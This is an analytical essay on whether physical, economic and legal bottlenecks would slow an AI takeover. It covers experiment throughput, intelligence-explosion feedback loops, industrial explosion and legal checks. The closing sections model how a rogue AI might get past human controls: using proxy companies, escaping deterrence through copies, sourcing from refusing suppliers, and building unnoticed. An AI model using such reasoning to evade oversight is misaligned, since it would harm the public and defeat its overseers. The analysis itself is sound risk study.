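A superintelligence could invent faster tests. Suppose a project needs ten consecutive tests of 100 days each. If the AI spends 200 days developing a method that cuts each test to ten days, the project takes 300 days instead of 1,000. Luuk rightly replies that someone must first validate a new method with slow experiments, but they only have to do this once. Luuk also admits that the simulation leaves out the possibility of faster tests.

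PoLARIS, a robotic platform from North Carolina State University and Brown University, ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية*. It made tiny light-emitting crystals in a stream of droplets, measured each sample, and used the result to choose the next recipe. Few experiments in biology could be as short as these, which averaged six minutes each.

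Running many tests at once makes research faster, but it also makes skill in choosing hypotheses less valuable. Laboratories often use plastic plates with 384 small wells, each holding a separate reaction. If only 5% of hypotheses are productive and a chemist fills a plate at random, about 19 wells should succeed, and the chance that none will is about three in a billion. A chemist who always chose correctly but could run only one test would get one success. Molecule.one's *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction* (2025) reports 12,000 reactions a week in the company's chemistry laboratory.

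Luuk objects that parallel testing does not shorten any single test, and that tests which depend on earlier results still have to wait for them. Both points are correct. Unlimited equipment could shorten a project only to the time taken by its longest chain of dependent tests.

That minimum can be far below the time projects take now. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, to a robotic laboratory at the company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making proteins without living cells, the robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. The laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best one made a standard protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

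A reaction in this project usually had to incubate for 20 hours. If all the plates in each round ran at once, six rounds of incubation would take only five days. The other 25 weeks or so were spent on work and delays that more machines, better planning or more staff might have shortened. The robots had to process about 580 plates. People prepared and loaded the chemicals, wrote the robots' protocols, and changed several solutions that the machines could not dispense accurately. GPT-5 also suggested enzymes that might have helped, but the team could not buy most of them. So the laboratory was slow mainly because of equipment, labour and supplies, and only slightly because of the chemistry.

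It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's reasoning. The largest jump came in the fourth round, when the team gave it internet access, data-analysis software and the paper describing the previous record. The team had also improved two of the main ingredients by then.

A test can also settle more than one question, and one run of a DNA sequencer answers millions. Luuk argues that richer results would add little, because a reasoner that chose experiments perfectly would already run close to the smallest possible number of them. But that number is the smallest only if each experiment gives one yes-or-no answer.

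Simulation can replace some experiments. Biologists used to spend months or years working out the shape of a single protein, and the AI system AlphaFold 2 now predicts many shapes in minutes. But it learned from well over 100,000 shapes that people had already measured. A superintelligence might need fewer examples, but in a field where nobody has measured much, it would probably have to begin with experiments.

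### Learning from very little data

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* is about how few examples a superintelligence would need to learn. In the story, people have an average IQ of 140, and the stars begin to flicker in a code that sends Earth one bit a second. After a month and a half, the bits received, about four million, form a single picture of another universe. The next picture arrives ten years later. Physicists study each picture for the whole decade, and by the fifth picture they can predict almost exactly what they will see.

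Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein fell far short of using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, as one hypothesis among others, by the third frame.

Mathematics limits how much can be learned from a given amount of data, but the limit is high. One bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Twenty bits could therefore be enough to pick out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A webcam records millions of bits a second, so this limit hardly constrains a superintelligence.

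The bits also have to be relevant, as Yudkowsky says. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* is a long reply to his webcam claim. When an apple falls one metre, the predictions of Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by roughly a billionth of a metre, which no webcam could detect. Newton's theory is also simpler, so a careful reasoner would prefer it. Astronomers needed precise records of Mercury's orbit and measurements of starlight bending round the Sun to decide between the two. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim, which was only that the AI would consider general relativity and might still favour Newton. But an engineer who needs to know which theory is true still has to make the measurement.

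The rest of the story also relies on experiments. The people discover that slow-witted aliens are running their universe as a simulation, and they succeed by using the aliens' data and equipment more cleverly than the aliens do. They get onto the aliens' internet, read their physics papers, and learn more from the experiments than the aliens had. Then they send orders to alien laboratories and trick somebody into mixing the products.

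The story's most useful lesson about a real superintelligence may be that it could make discoveries from data that already exists. Scientists have published an enormous amount of data, and nobody has read more than a tiny part of it. If it already contains what an AI needs for some dangerous technology, the AI passes Luuk's second step at once and can skip the third. Nobody knows how many such discoveries there are.

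### Chaos and computational complexity

Some things are hard to work out even with good data and a correct theory. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson give the weather as an example in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. Forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten they are worse than a guess from historical averages.

Better measurements improve forecasts only a little. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, making the first measurements a thousand times as accurate gives only about ten more days of useful forecasts, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Another thousandfold improvement gives another ten days. Quantum uncertainty eventually prevents any further improvement, however intelligent the forecaster is.

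Heninger and Johnson suspect that human brains are partly chaotic too, which would make people harder to manipulate precisely. But ordinary con artists manipulate people without precise forecasts.

Readers who replied to Heninger and Johnson objected that intelligent agents can work around what they cannot predict. People cannot forecast the weather a month ahead, but they build houses that withstand a wide range of weather. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. One reader added that chaotic systems are especially easy to steer, since a tiny push can have a large effect later. Another answered that this works only if the agent keeps observing the system and correcting its course, and that other agents may be pushing back. Chaos therefore seems a more serious obstacle to predicting a war or a market over several years, as some plans require, than to designing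 a machine, since engineers can usually choose designs that behave predictably.

Computational complexity is the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For some problems, the work grows so fast that no computer could solve the large cases exactly. The writer Ramez Naam has argued that this growth makes a sudden intelligence explosion very unlikely. In one version of his model, a designer with intelligence 1 can build a machine with intelligence 2, and the difficulty of a design grows with the square of the intelligence it aims for. Given the same time, the new machine can build one with intelligence 2.8, which can build one with 3.4. Later machines get closer to 4 but never pass it.

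The essayist Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that such arguments misuse complexity theory. Most of the theory's results concern perfect answers to the worst possible cases, and useful answers often take far less computation. For example, the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is famously hard. Yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. An AI could also run faster code, use more computers, or change the problem, as people do when they paint lines on a warehouse floor so that a robot with poor vision can work well there. Complexity limits people too, so it does not stop an AI from being much better than they are.

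Gwern's reply seems convincing about computation. Naam's sequence stops at 4 partly because each machine gets the same hardware and the same time as the last. But good approximations are easiest to find when a computer can score its own answers, as it can by adding up the length of a route. No formula gives the side effects of a new drug, so a chemist who simulates one has to compare the simulation with real patients or animals to find out how wrong it is.

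### A proof in 88 hours and a reaction in 31 days

Two projects from the autumn of 2026 show the difference between the two kinds of checking. The first concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof, with access to a stored copy of the internet and the ability to run code. OpenAI's staff encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches and passed useful ideas between them.

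The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. Another AI model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it. The paper is 166 pages long, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, and human referees would probably need far more than 17 hours to check it. The Lean check gave mathematicians immediate confidence in the result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

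The second project looked for a new chemical reaction. Google's Gemini 4 worked with Maria, a Molecule.one AI system that directs a robotic laboratory. They started on 2 October and had an idea within three days. The aim was to remove a nitrogen atom from a molecule and join two common building blocks of drugs with a carbon–carbon bond. *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"*, published by РБК-Україна, reports that on 12 October the system planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and chemists then corrected the plan.

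The first experiments mostly failed because nearly all of them contained two incompatible ingredients, a problem neither the chemists nor the AI had foreseen. One experiment happened to leave out the ingredient that caused the problem, and it worked. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, the next round succeeded in 37 of 96 attempts, and six of the last seven reactions worked in a single container. By 1 November the team had shown that the reaction worked with a broad range of starting materials. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* gives the total time as 31 days.

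| | Navier–Stokes proof | Chemical reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the idea | About 88 hours | Three days |
| Planning the tests | None needed | 30 minutes for the first 384 |
| Checking | 17 hours | About 20 days, including analysis and new plans |
| Whole project | About 105 hours | 31 days |

Checking took about 16% of the time in the mathematics project and up to two-thirds in the chemistry project. The comparison is rough because the mathematical problem was much harder, OpenAI spent millions of dollars on it, and the 20 days in the laboratory include some thinking by people and machines. Still, the chemists and their AI took about as long to find an idea as the agents took to solve a problem that had been open for 90 years, and the chemistry project then had most of a month's work left.

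A more intelligent system might have shortened that month by spotting the incompatible ingredients in advance, which could have saved most of a round of experiments. Part of the testing time was therefore due to an error in reasoning. The system would still have had to show that the reaction worked.

AI-led chemistry already seems to be getting faster. In an earlier project, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Maria improved a different reaction that chemists use to make drugs. They ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds and raised the average yield from 16.6% to 25.2%, according to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*. That project took three months from first idea to finished paper, Jastrzebski reports in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, whereas the Gemini 4 project took one. The Gemini 4 team thinks such systems could eventually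 run thousands of research projects in parallel, but that would require far more robots, chemicals and laboratory space than Molecule.one has now.

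## Chips, energy and factories

An AI needs physical equipment even to think, and it runs on chips that very few factories can make. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide by the research group Epoch AI, TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, most of them in Taiwan. Each chip also needs fast memory, which comes mostly from three other companies. A shortage of that memory may have been the main limit on chip production in late 2025. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that the factories use to print features smaller than a virus onto silicon.

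Chips also fail and go out of date. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a 54-day training run on about 16,000 chips that stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. Software can restart such a run, but a technician has to replace the broken parts. Epoch AI found that developers stop using a leading chip design to train their largest models a median of 3.9 years after its release. An AI cut off from its suppliers could therefore keep running for a while, perhaps years, but with fewer and older chips than its rivals.

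An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, roughly as much as a microwave oven. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) puts the total for AI at tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Less than half of the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips themselves, and much of the rest goes to cooling them. Companies have had trouble connecting to the grid, so some have put gas turbines next to their data centres. Elon Musk's company xAI used this approach to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days.

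Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle as the largest data centre, with computers that could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. xAI's Colossus 2 was second with about 946, and Epoch AI projects that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin will reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. All of these figures are estimates. Epoch AI learns of such sites from company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, and studies them using satellite images and permits. Anyone who wanted to cut off or attack one of these sites could therefore find it.

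The supply of compute is still growing very quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold growth in 2023. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the most recent year.

### Three feedback loops

So far, people have produced nearly all of this growth. If AI did the work, better AI could lead to more compute, and more compute to better AI. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three such loops, through better software, better chip designs and more chips. It measures all three in "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. Doubling the number of chips doubles effective compute, and so does a training method that needs half as much calculation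 for the same result.

In the software loop, AI systems find better ways to train AI, and the resulting models find still better ways. The only physical inputs are the chips and electricity the developer already has. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate the ceiling on this loop by comparing models with people. A person's brain does about 10²⁴ calculations in a lifetime of learning. They assume that training a future GPT-6 would take 10²⁹, so software could improve 100,000-fold by learning as efficiently as a person. They estimate that it could then become another 10⁴ to 10¹² times more efficient, because people spend little of their lives studying and brains evolved through blind search. The total improvement is between 10⁹-fold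 and 10¹⁷-fold, with a midpoint of 10¹³.

The width of that range is more informative than its midpoint. The starting figure now looks too high, since Ostrovsky estimates that recent training runs used around 10²⁶ calculations. If a model trained with that many calculations could match people, the first gap would be only 100-fold and the ceiling would fall by a factor of 1,000.

A software explosion would concentrate power among the owners of the chips and the algorithms, who would most likely be in the United States. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

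In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. It still needs laboratories to test new hardware, and existing chip factories need many months to adopt each new design and produce enough chips to matter. Davidson and colleagues think chips of the present kind could become about 200 times as energy-efficient. The ultimate limit depends on the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which is also one of Takahashi's constraints. At about ten erasures per calculation, a perfect conventional chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule. Chips in early 2025 did about 10¹³, which left room for a three-millionfold improvement.

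Takahashi's ratio is only about 3,500 because it concerns a single switch. The energy a chip now uses for one calculation would operate about 10,000 such switches, so most of the remaining thousandfold improvement would have to come from using fewer switches and moving data less.

Power would be more widely spread in this loop, because Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all have companies that the United States could not easily replace.

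The chip production loop needs the most physical inputs. Robots would mine the materials, build the chip factories and run them, and the extra chips would run AI that designed better robots. A new chip factory takes years to build. Davidson and colleagues base their estimate of the loop's upper limit on energy. In early 2025 AI used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and they suppose this share could rise a hundredfold. They also estimate that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to AI by 300,000. Capturing all the Sun's light from space would multiply it by another billion. Forethought expects this loop to favour countries with strong industry and permissive rules, such as China and the Gulf states.

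| Loop | Physical inputs | Main delay | Room to grow | Who would hold power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Existing chips and electricity | About three months to train a model | About 10¹² to 10¹³, very uncertain | Owners of chips and algorithms |
| Chip technology | Laboratories and existing chip factories | Many months to refit and print chips | About 10⁶ | The same, plus the chip supply chain |
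| Chip production | Mines, energy, robots and new factories | Years to build a factory | About 10⁵ on Earth | Countries with a broad industrial base |

People are already running the two hardware loops. At the present growth rate of 2.5 times a year, they would reach the combined hardware ceiling of about 10¹¹ in about 28 years. But this pace is expensive. In June 2026, an article listed under Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that by the third quarter the five largest buyers would be spending more on equipment than their businesses generate in cash.

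### Whether growth would speed up

A loop can run without causing an explosion. By Forethought's test, it accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output, because each doubling then comes sooner than the last. For software, Forethought's central estimate is 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research effort, but the range is 0.4 to 3.6, so it puts the chance that the software loop accelerates by itself at about 50%. It puts the chance at about 65% for chip technology, about 80% for chip production, and about 90% for all three loops running together. The estimates exclude the effects of regulation and conflict.

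The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such growth assumptions need much stronger evidence than anyone has offered. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) argues against the idea of a sustained acceleration that leaves machines as far above people as people are above mice. Thorstad points out that rapid growth often stops. A 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but the population is now a little over eight billion.

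Thorstad's second objection is that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but only because the industry increased its research effort about eighteenfold. Forethought draws the opposite conclusion from a similar history. Over those 43 years, the transistor count doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the transistor count. Ideas did get harder to find, but not fast enough to rule out acceleration if the number of AI researchers had grown along with the transistor count. The weakness in this reply is that the industry's effort included money and test equipment, while an AI workforce would directly increase only the number of researchers.

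Thorstad also argues that one slow step can hold up everything else. Better hardware requires mines, factories, specialised equipment and electricity, and he finds it implausible that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This argument seems right about any sudden jump that depends on hardware. It is weaker against a takeoff lasting ten years, and it does not apply to software that runs on existing chips unless experiments are the slow step. He also points to physical limits, since the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms wide and packing more of them together makes chips overheat. The minimum energy for erasing a bit is low enough that much better chips are physically possible, but that does not mean anyone will find out how to make them.

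His last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the quantities engineers measure. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in compute has brought only linear gains. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become that much more intelligent. Forethought partly agrees. It estimates that reaching software's ceiling, about 10¹³, would be worth about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Nobody knows whether four such jumps would produce a superintelligence.

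Another limit is how long each trip round a loop takes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, begins with an equation common in models of self-improvement:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is the AI's capability, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If r = 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, A becomes infinite in a finite time. The equation treats the feedback as continuous, but an AI has to finish training its successor before the successor can help. Ord calls the length of each such cycle the generation time.

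If k = 1, r = 2 and A starts at 1, the continuous equation makes A infinite after one unit of time. If A instead grows in steps, increasing by A² each time, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. With three-month generations, A passes three million after 15 months and the software ceiling of about 10¹³ after 18. So a fixed generation time prevents infinite growth but still allows an extremely fast takeoff.

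Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. Cycles of two years, one year, six months and so on would all fit within four years, but the total length of cycles of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on has no limit. Real generation times probably have a minimum, since training takes time and building factories takes longer. This counts against the last part of a model of Bostrom's, described by Thorstad, in which intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite about three days later, at 18 months.

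### The software loop in 2026

AI does a growing share of AI research. Anthropic says its model Claude now writes over 90% of the company's code, according to the news site The Decoder. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026, agents at the company completed about 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

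AI can do a larger share of the work without speeding up progress, so METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the speed of progress directly at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders cannot check the part most relevant to resource limits.

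A second measurement is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first and largest stage of its training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the company's latest models. Loss began to fall much faster in 2026.

OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If so, much of what sounds like the start of a software explosion came from buying more chips. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The curve also exaggerates the change in overall progress, because pretraining loss does not capture how greatly OpenAI's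 models improved between 2023 and 2025 through later stages of training.

AI systems have done worse when they had to come up with the ideas. METR tested them on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spent about $2,500 of working time on each 1% improvement. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster, whereas people would have made it about 4% faster for the same money. Two others' apparent gains turned out to be random noise. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle but many were not very original. All of these models are now out of date.

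Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter research tasks than popular forecasts predicted, and that the gap is growing. Together, these results suggest that AI now speeds up research mostly by doing the engineering. That would explain how progress at one company could double while its models remained poor inventors. The loop would become much stronger if the models learned to invent.

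### Compute for experiments

Whether the software loop could run on a fixed stock of chips depends largely on how much compute a useful experiment needs. Ostrovsky reports that the final training run takes less than a quarter of the research compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest goes to experiments, dead ends and unreleased models.

Suppose a developer has three times as much compute for experiments as for its final run. If each informative experiment uses a tenth as much compute as the final run, the developer can run 30 per generation. If experiments that use a thousandth as much are informative enough, it can run 3,000. Hiring a million AI researchers changes neither number, though it may change which experiments the developer runs, and that could help a lot. METR's interviews about the contest suggested that most of the human work had gone into ideas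 that failed. If nine out of ten experiments fail, researchers who always chose correctly could get at most ten times as many successes from the same chips.

The sceptics' main evidence is Whitfill and Wu's estimate that AI researchers could hardly substitute for large experiments. OpenAI's survey of its researchers offers weaker evidence. The median respondent would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months and, in answer to a separate question, 40% of its staff. The researchers evidently valued the agents highly, but seemed more reluctant to lose compute than to lose colleagues.

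However, better software lets developers run more experiments with the same chips. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, a developer can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. This helps only as long as researchers can learn from models smaller than the best ones.

Even in Anthropic's most extreme scenario, full self-improvement, compute still limits the pace of progress. The Decoder reports that the company describes compute as the only limit. The pace could be very fast if each chip produced far more progress than it does now, or it could roughly match how fast companies can buy chips. All measurements so far come from years when the supply of compute was more than doubling, so they cannot show how far software would advance without new hardware.

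### From better workers to robot factories

The same kind of feedback could spread to the rest of industry. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages, which would begin later than the intelligence explosion because there is less data on physical tasks, and go more slowly because building a factory takes longer than training a model.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones so that it can watch what they do and advise each of them. It also reorganises the factory. Forethought estimates that individual workers would become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that people who had lost office jobs would double the number of manual workers. Together these changes would multiply today's output by 12, which Forethought rounds to about ten.

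This estimate may be too high. The threefold gain comes from comparing the best firms with the average, and some of the best firms' advantage probably comes from better machinery, which advice cannot provide. Twice as many workers would also need more tools and buildings. The stage depends entirely on people agreeing to take part.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. A group of factories can do this if together they can make every part of every machine they contain, so no single robot has to copy itself. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, but Forethought expects doubling to take about one year once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies.

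It reaches its estimate of about a year in two ways. The first uses American manufacturing, which produced about 48 cents of value in 2022 for each dollar of its physical capital. At that rate it could replace its capital in about two years, and better management might halve the time. The second considers a robot that works day and night at twice the average pace of a manual worker. It would do the work of six people who each earn about $40,000 a year, so a robot that costs $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But the robots would need new factories, which cost far more to build than old ones cost to rent, and building them in weeks would cost even more. Adjusting for these costs and for cheap AI labour brings the second estimate to about a year as well.

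In the third stage, tiny machines build things molecule by molecule, and their numbers double in days or weeks.

### Input-output tables

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes a more detailed calculation using input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium, for example, includes electricity, ore and machining. The economist Wassily Leontief invented the method in the 1930s, and his 1945 projection of American steel needs for 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

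A fully automated economy has to make everything it uses, including its workers. In a standard version of the mathematics, an economy can grow steadily at the rate g if

x = Ux + (d + g)Sx

The list x gives every industry's yearly output. The table U shows what each unit of output uses up, such as parts and power. The table S shows the machines and buildings each unit requires, including robots and computer chips, and d is the fraction of them that wears out each year. The output left after supplies and repairs goes into expansion.

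Suppose an economy has only one industry, and $1 of yearly output uses up 20 cents of supplies and needs $1 of machinery, a tenth of which wears out each year. That leaves 70 cents for new machinery, so the industry grows at 70% a year and, if it reinvests continuously, doubles in about a year. These numbers are invented, but Binder did a similar calculation with 2017 American data on 402 industries and also got a doubling time of about a year. The doubling time stayed well under two years even when he allowed for the time it takes to build things. A tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips made little difference, because they are a small part of the total.

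The result is surprising because real economies take decades to double. Binder argues that they grow slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Extra factories would be of little use today because nobody would be available to work in them. Robots would remove that limit. An economy that reinvested half its output would still double every 20 months.

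The result applies to an economy that is already automated. Getting there would take longer, because machine tools are scarce and electricity is slow to expand. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. He assumes an AI that can do any human job at a competitive cost, but says current systems are not close to that.

### Mines, building sites and permits

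Thorstad's point about slow steps applies to factories even more than to chips. New mines commonly take more than a decade to open, though finance and permits account for much of that time. Binder replies that mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would hardly affect growth. He expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold, and thinks switching to solar and nuclear power would lengthen the economy's doubling time to about two years.

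His reply works for costs but not necessarily for shortages. An input can be a tiny share of spending and still stop production if nothing can replace it. The memory shortage of 2025 showed how one component can hold back a whole industry. The tables average over many goods and assume that each industry expands in step with the others. A planner using a superintelligence might anticipate shortages and design around them, but could not immediately get materials from mines that had not yet been opened.

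Construction is less of an obstacle than it first appears if industrial capacity doubles every year. Companies normally take a year or two to build a factory, but they can sometimes go much faster, as xAI did when it set up its Colossus data center in 122 days. Today's building methods could not keep up with doubling every few weeks, however much money was spent.

Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, because everyone whose job had disappeared could do the remaining tasks. This assumes that those people would have the right skills and want the work.

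He accepts that permit rules would slow the process but doubts that they could stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than those that refused. This argument applies to countries, but a rogue AI cannot pass its own laws, so it would need a government's help or a way to build without being noticed.

### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology would offer a way around most of these problems. With a nanofactory like the one in Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson, for example, the weapon designer would need only that machine, raw materials and energy, rather than a worldwide supply chain.

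Forethought bases its argument for fast doubling on biology. Smaller organisms tend to reproduce faster, partly because they have more surface for their weight and can absorb materials more quickly. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build complicated machines. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days in ideal conditions, and rats in about six weeks. Forethought treats doubling in days or weeks as an upper limit on speed and does not predict that people or AIs will reach it.

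Chemists have disputed whether such machines could work. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed general-purpose molecular assemblers in the 1980s. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, objected in 2001 that an assembler's "fingers" would be made of atoms too, and so would be too fat to fit around a chemical reaction and too sticky to let go of what they held. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers and that enzymes and ribosomes already assemble molecules precisely. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, and that living things cannot make steel or silicon crystals. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurate such manufacturing might become.

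Living cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves from cheap ingredients, but not that similar machines could make chips or missiles. A superintelligence might work out the chemistry faster than people have, but it would still have to make and test its first devices in ordinary laboratories. A biological weapon would avoid much of this difficulty because cells can already make it.

### Ten doublings

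Suppose an actor controls 0.1% of the world's industry and uses all its output to expand. Ten doublings multiply its industry by 1,024, to slightly more than the world's present total. This takes ten years at one doubling a year, or ten weeks at one a week. Ten weeks is less time than xAI needed to get its 140-megawatt data centre running.

The time it takes the stock of robots to double might also fall as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. Forethought expects the stock's growth rate to double after the stock itself has doubled between one and five times.

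| Assumption | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| Every two years, for example without fossil fuels | 20 years |
| Every 20 months, with half of output reinvested | 16 years 8 months |
| Every year | 10 years |
| A year at first, with the growth rate doubling after every five doublings | 7.5 years |
| The same, but after every three doublings | About 5.4 years |
| The same, but after every doubling | About 2 years |
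| Every week | 10 weeks |

Other people's industry would probably grow too. If the rest of the world doubled every two years while the actor doubled every year, catching up would take about 20 years. If everyone doubled at the same rate, the actor would stay at 0.1%. One actor would therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage from an industrial explosion only if its industry grew faster than its rivals' or started growing much earlier. The time this took would also matter, because rivals could copy the actor's methods, sue it or go to war within ten years, but might not even agree on what was happening within ten weeks.

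An actor that starts with a thousandth as much industry needs only ten more doublings to reach the same size. That takes ten more years if industry doubles every year, or ten more weeks if it doubles every week. An AI with no industry has nothing to double, so it has to get its first machines from people.

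## Law, money and human cooperation

People usually sell, lend or operate machines only on certain conditions, and a large project has to meet many people's conditions at once.

A company that wants to build a plant to make industrial solvents has to register with the state and name its directors. A bank checks who the directors are and asks where their money came from. The company needs a landowner willing to sell and a local authority willing to allow the plant, often after a public hearing where neighbours can object. An environmental agency limits what the plant may release, and a safety agency may ask for a plan for fires and leaks. Lenders and insurers send engineers to check the design. Equipment makers want a deposit, and if their products could also help to make weapons, export laws may require them to ask about the buyer's plans. The electricity company has to agree to connect the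 plant. A few hundred people have to take the jobs, and inspectors have to approve the finished plant.

People can rely on these agreements because somebody can enforce them. Property law lets the landowner call the police if the company builds on the land without buying it. Contract law lets strangers trade, since a supplier can sue a customer who does not pay. Licensing lets an agency stop a dangerous project before it hurts anyone. Identity checks link each promise to a person whom a court can punish, and concern for reputation often keeps people to their word where courts are too slow or expensive to use. The company still needs people's consent after the plant opens, because a bank can freeze its account and a judge can close the plant.

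### Which agreements would bind an AI

An AI that worked openly for the company would face nearly all the same requirements. It could write the permit application in an hour and predict most of the engineers' questions, but the neighbours would still be entitled to a hearing.

Courts do not treat an AI as a legal person, so a rogue AI, unlike a human, would need a person or company to own the land and sign the contracts. Once it has one, many of the checks are less useful against it than they are against people. The bank examines the directors and their money, and both may be legitimate. The threat of prison deters the directors, but it probably would not deter an AI with copies of itself elsewhere.

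A refusal is often only a nuisance. If five suppliers sell the same reactor and each independently has a 50% chance of refusing, the company still has a 97% chance of finding one who agrees. A report to the police is much more serious because a single report can end the project. If each of 200 workers independently had a 1% chance of discovering an illegal purpose and reporting it, the chance that nobody reported it would be only about 13%. Permits are also hard to get around because usually only one office issues them.

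The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a similar argument in a reply to readers at Understanding AI. He imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, and asks how it would build an army. Officials would want to meet the chief executive before they let anyone build a large factory, and the workers would realise what they were making. If the AI built on an empty island instead, it would first need ports and airports, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could produce small arms but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war. Lee admits that a superintelligence might think of something he cannot.

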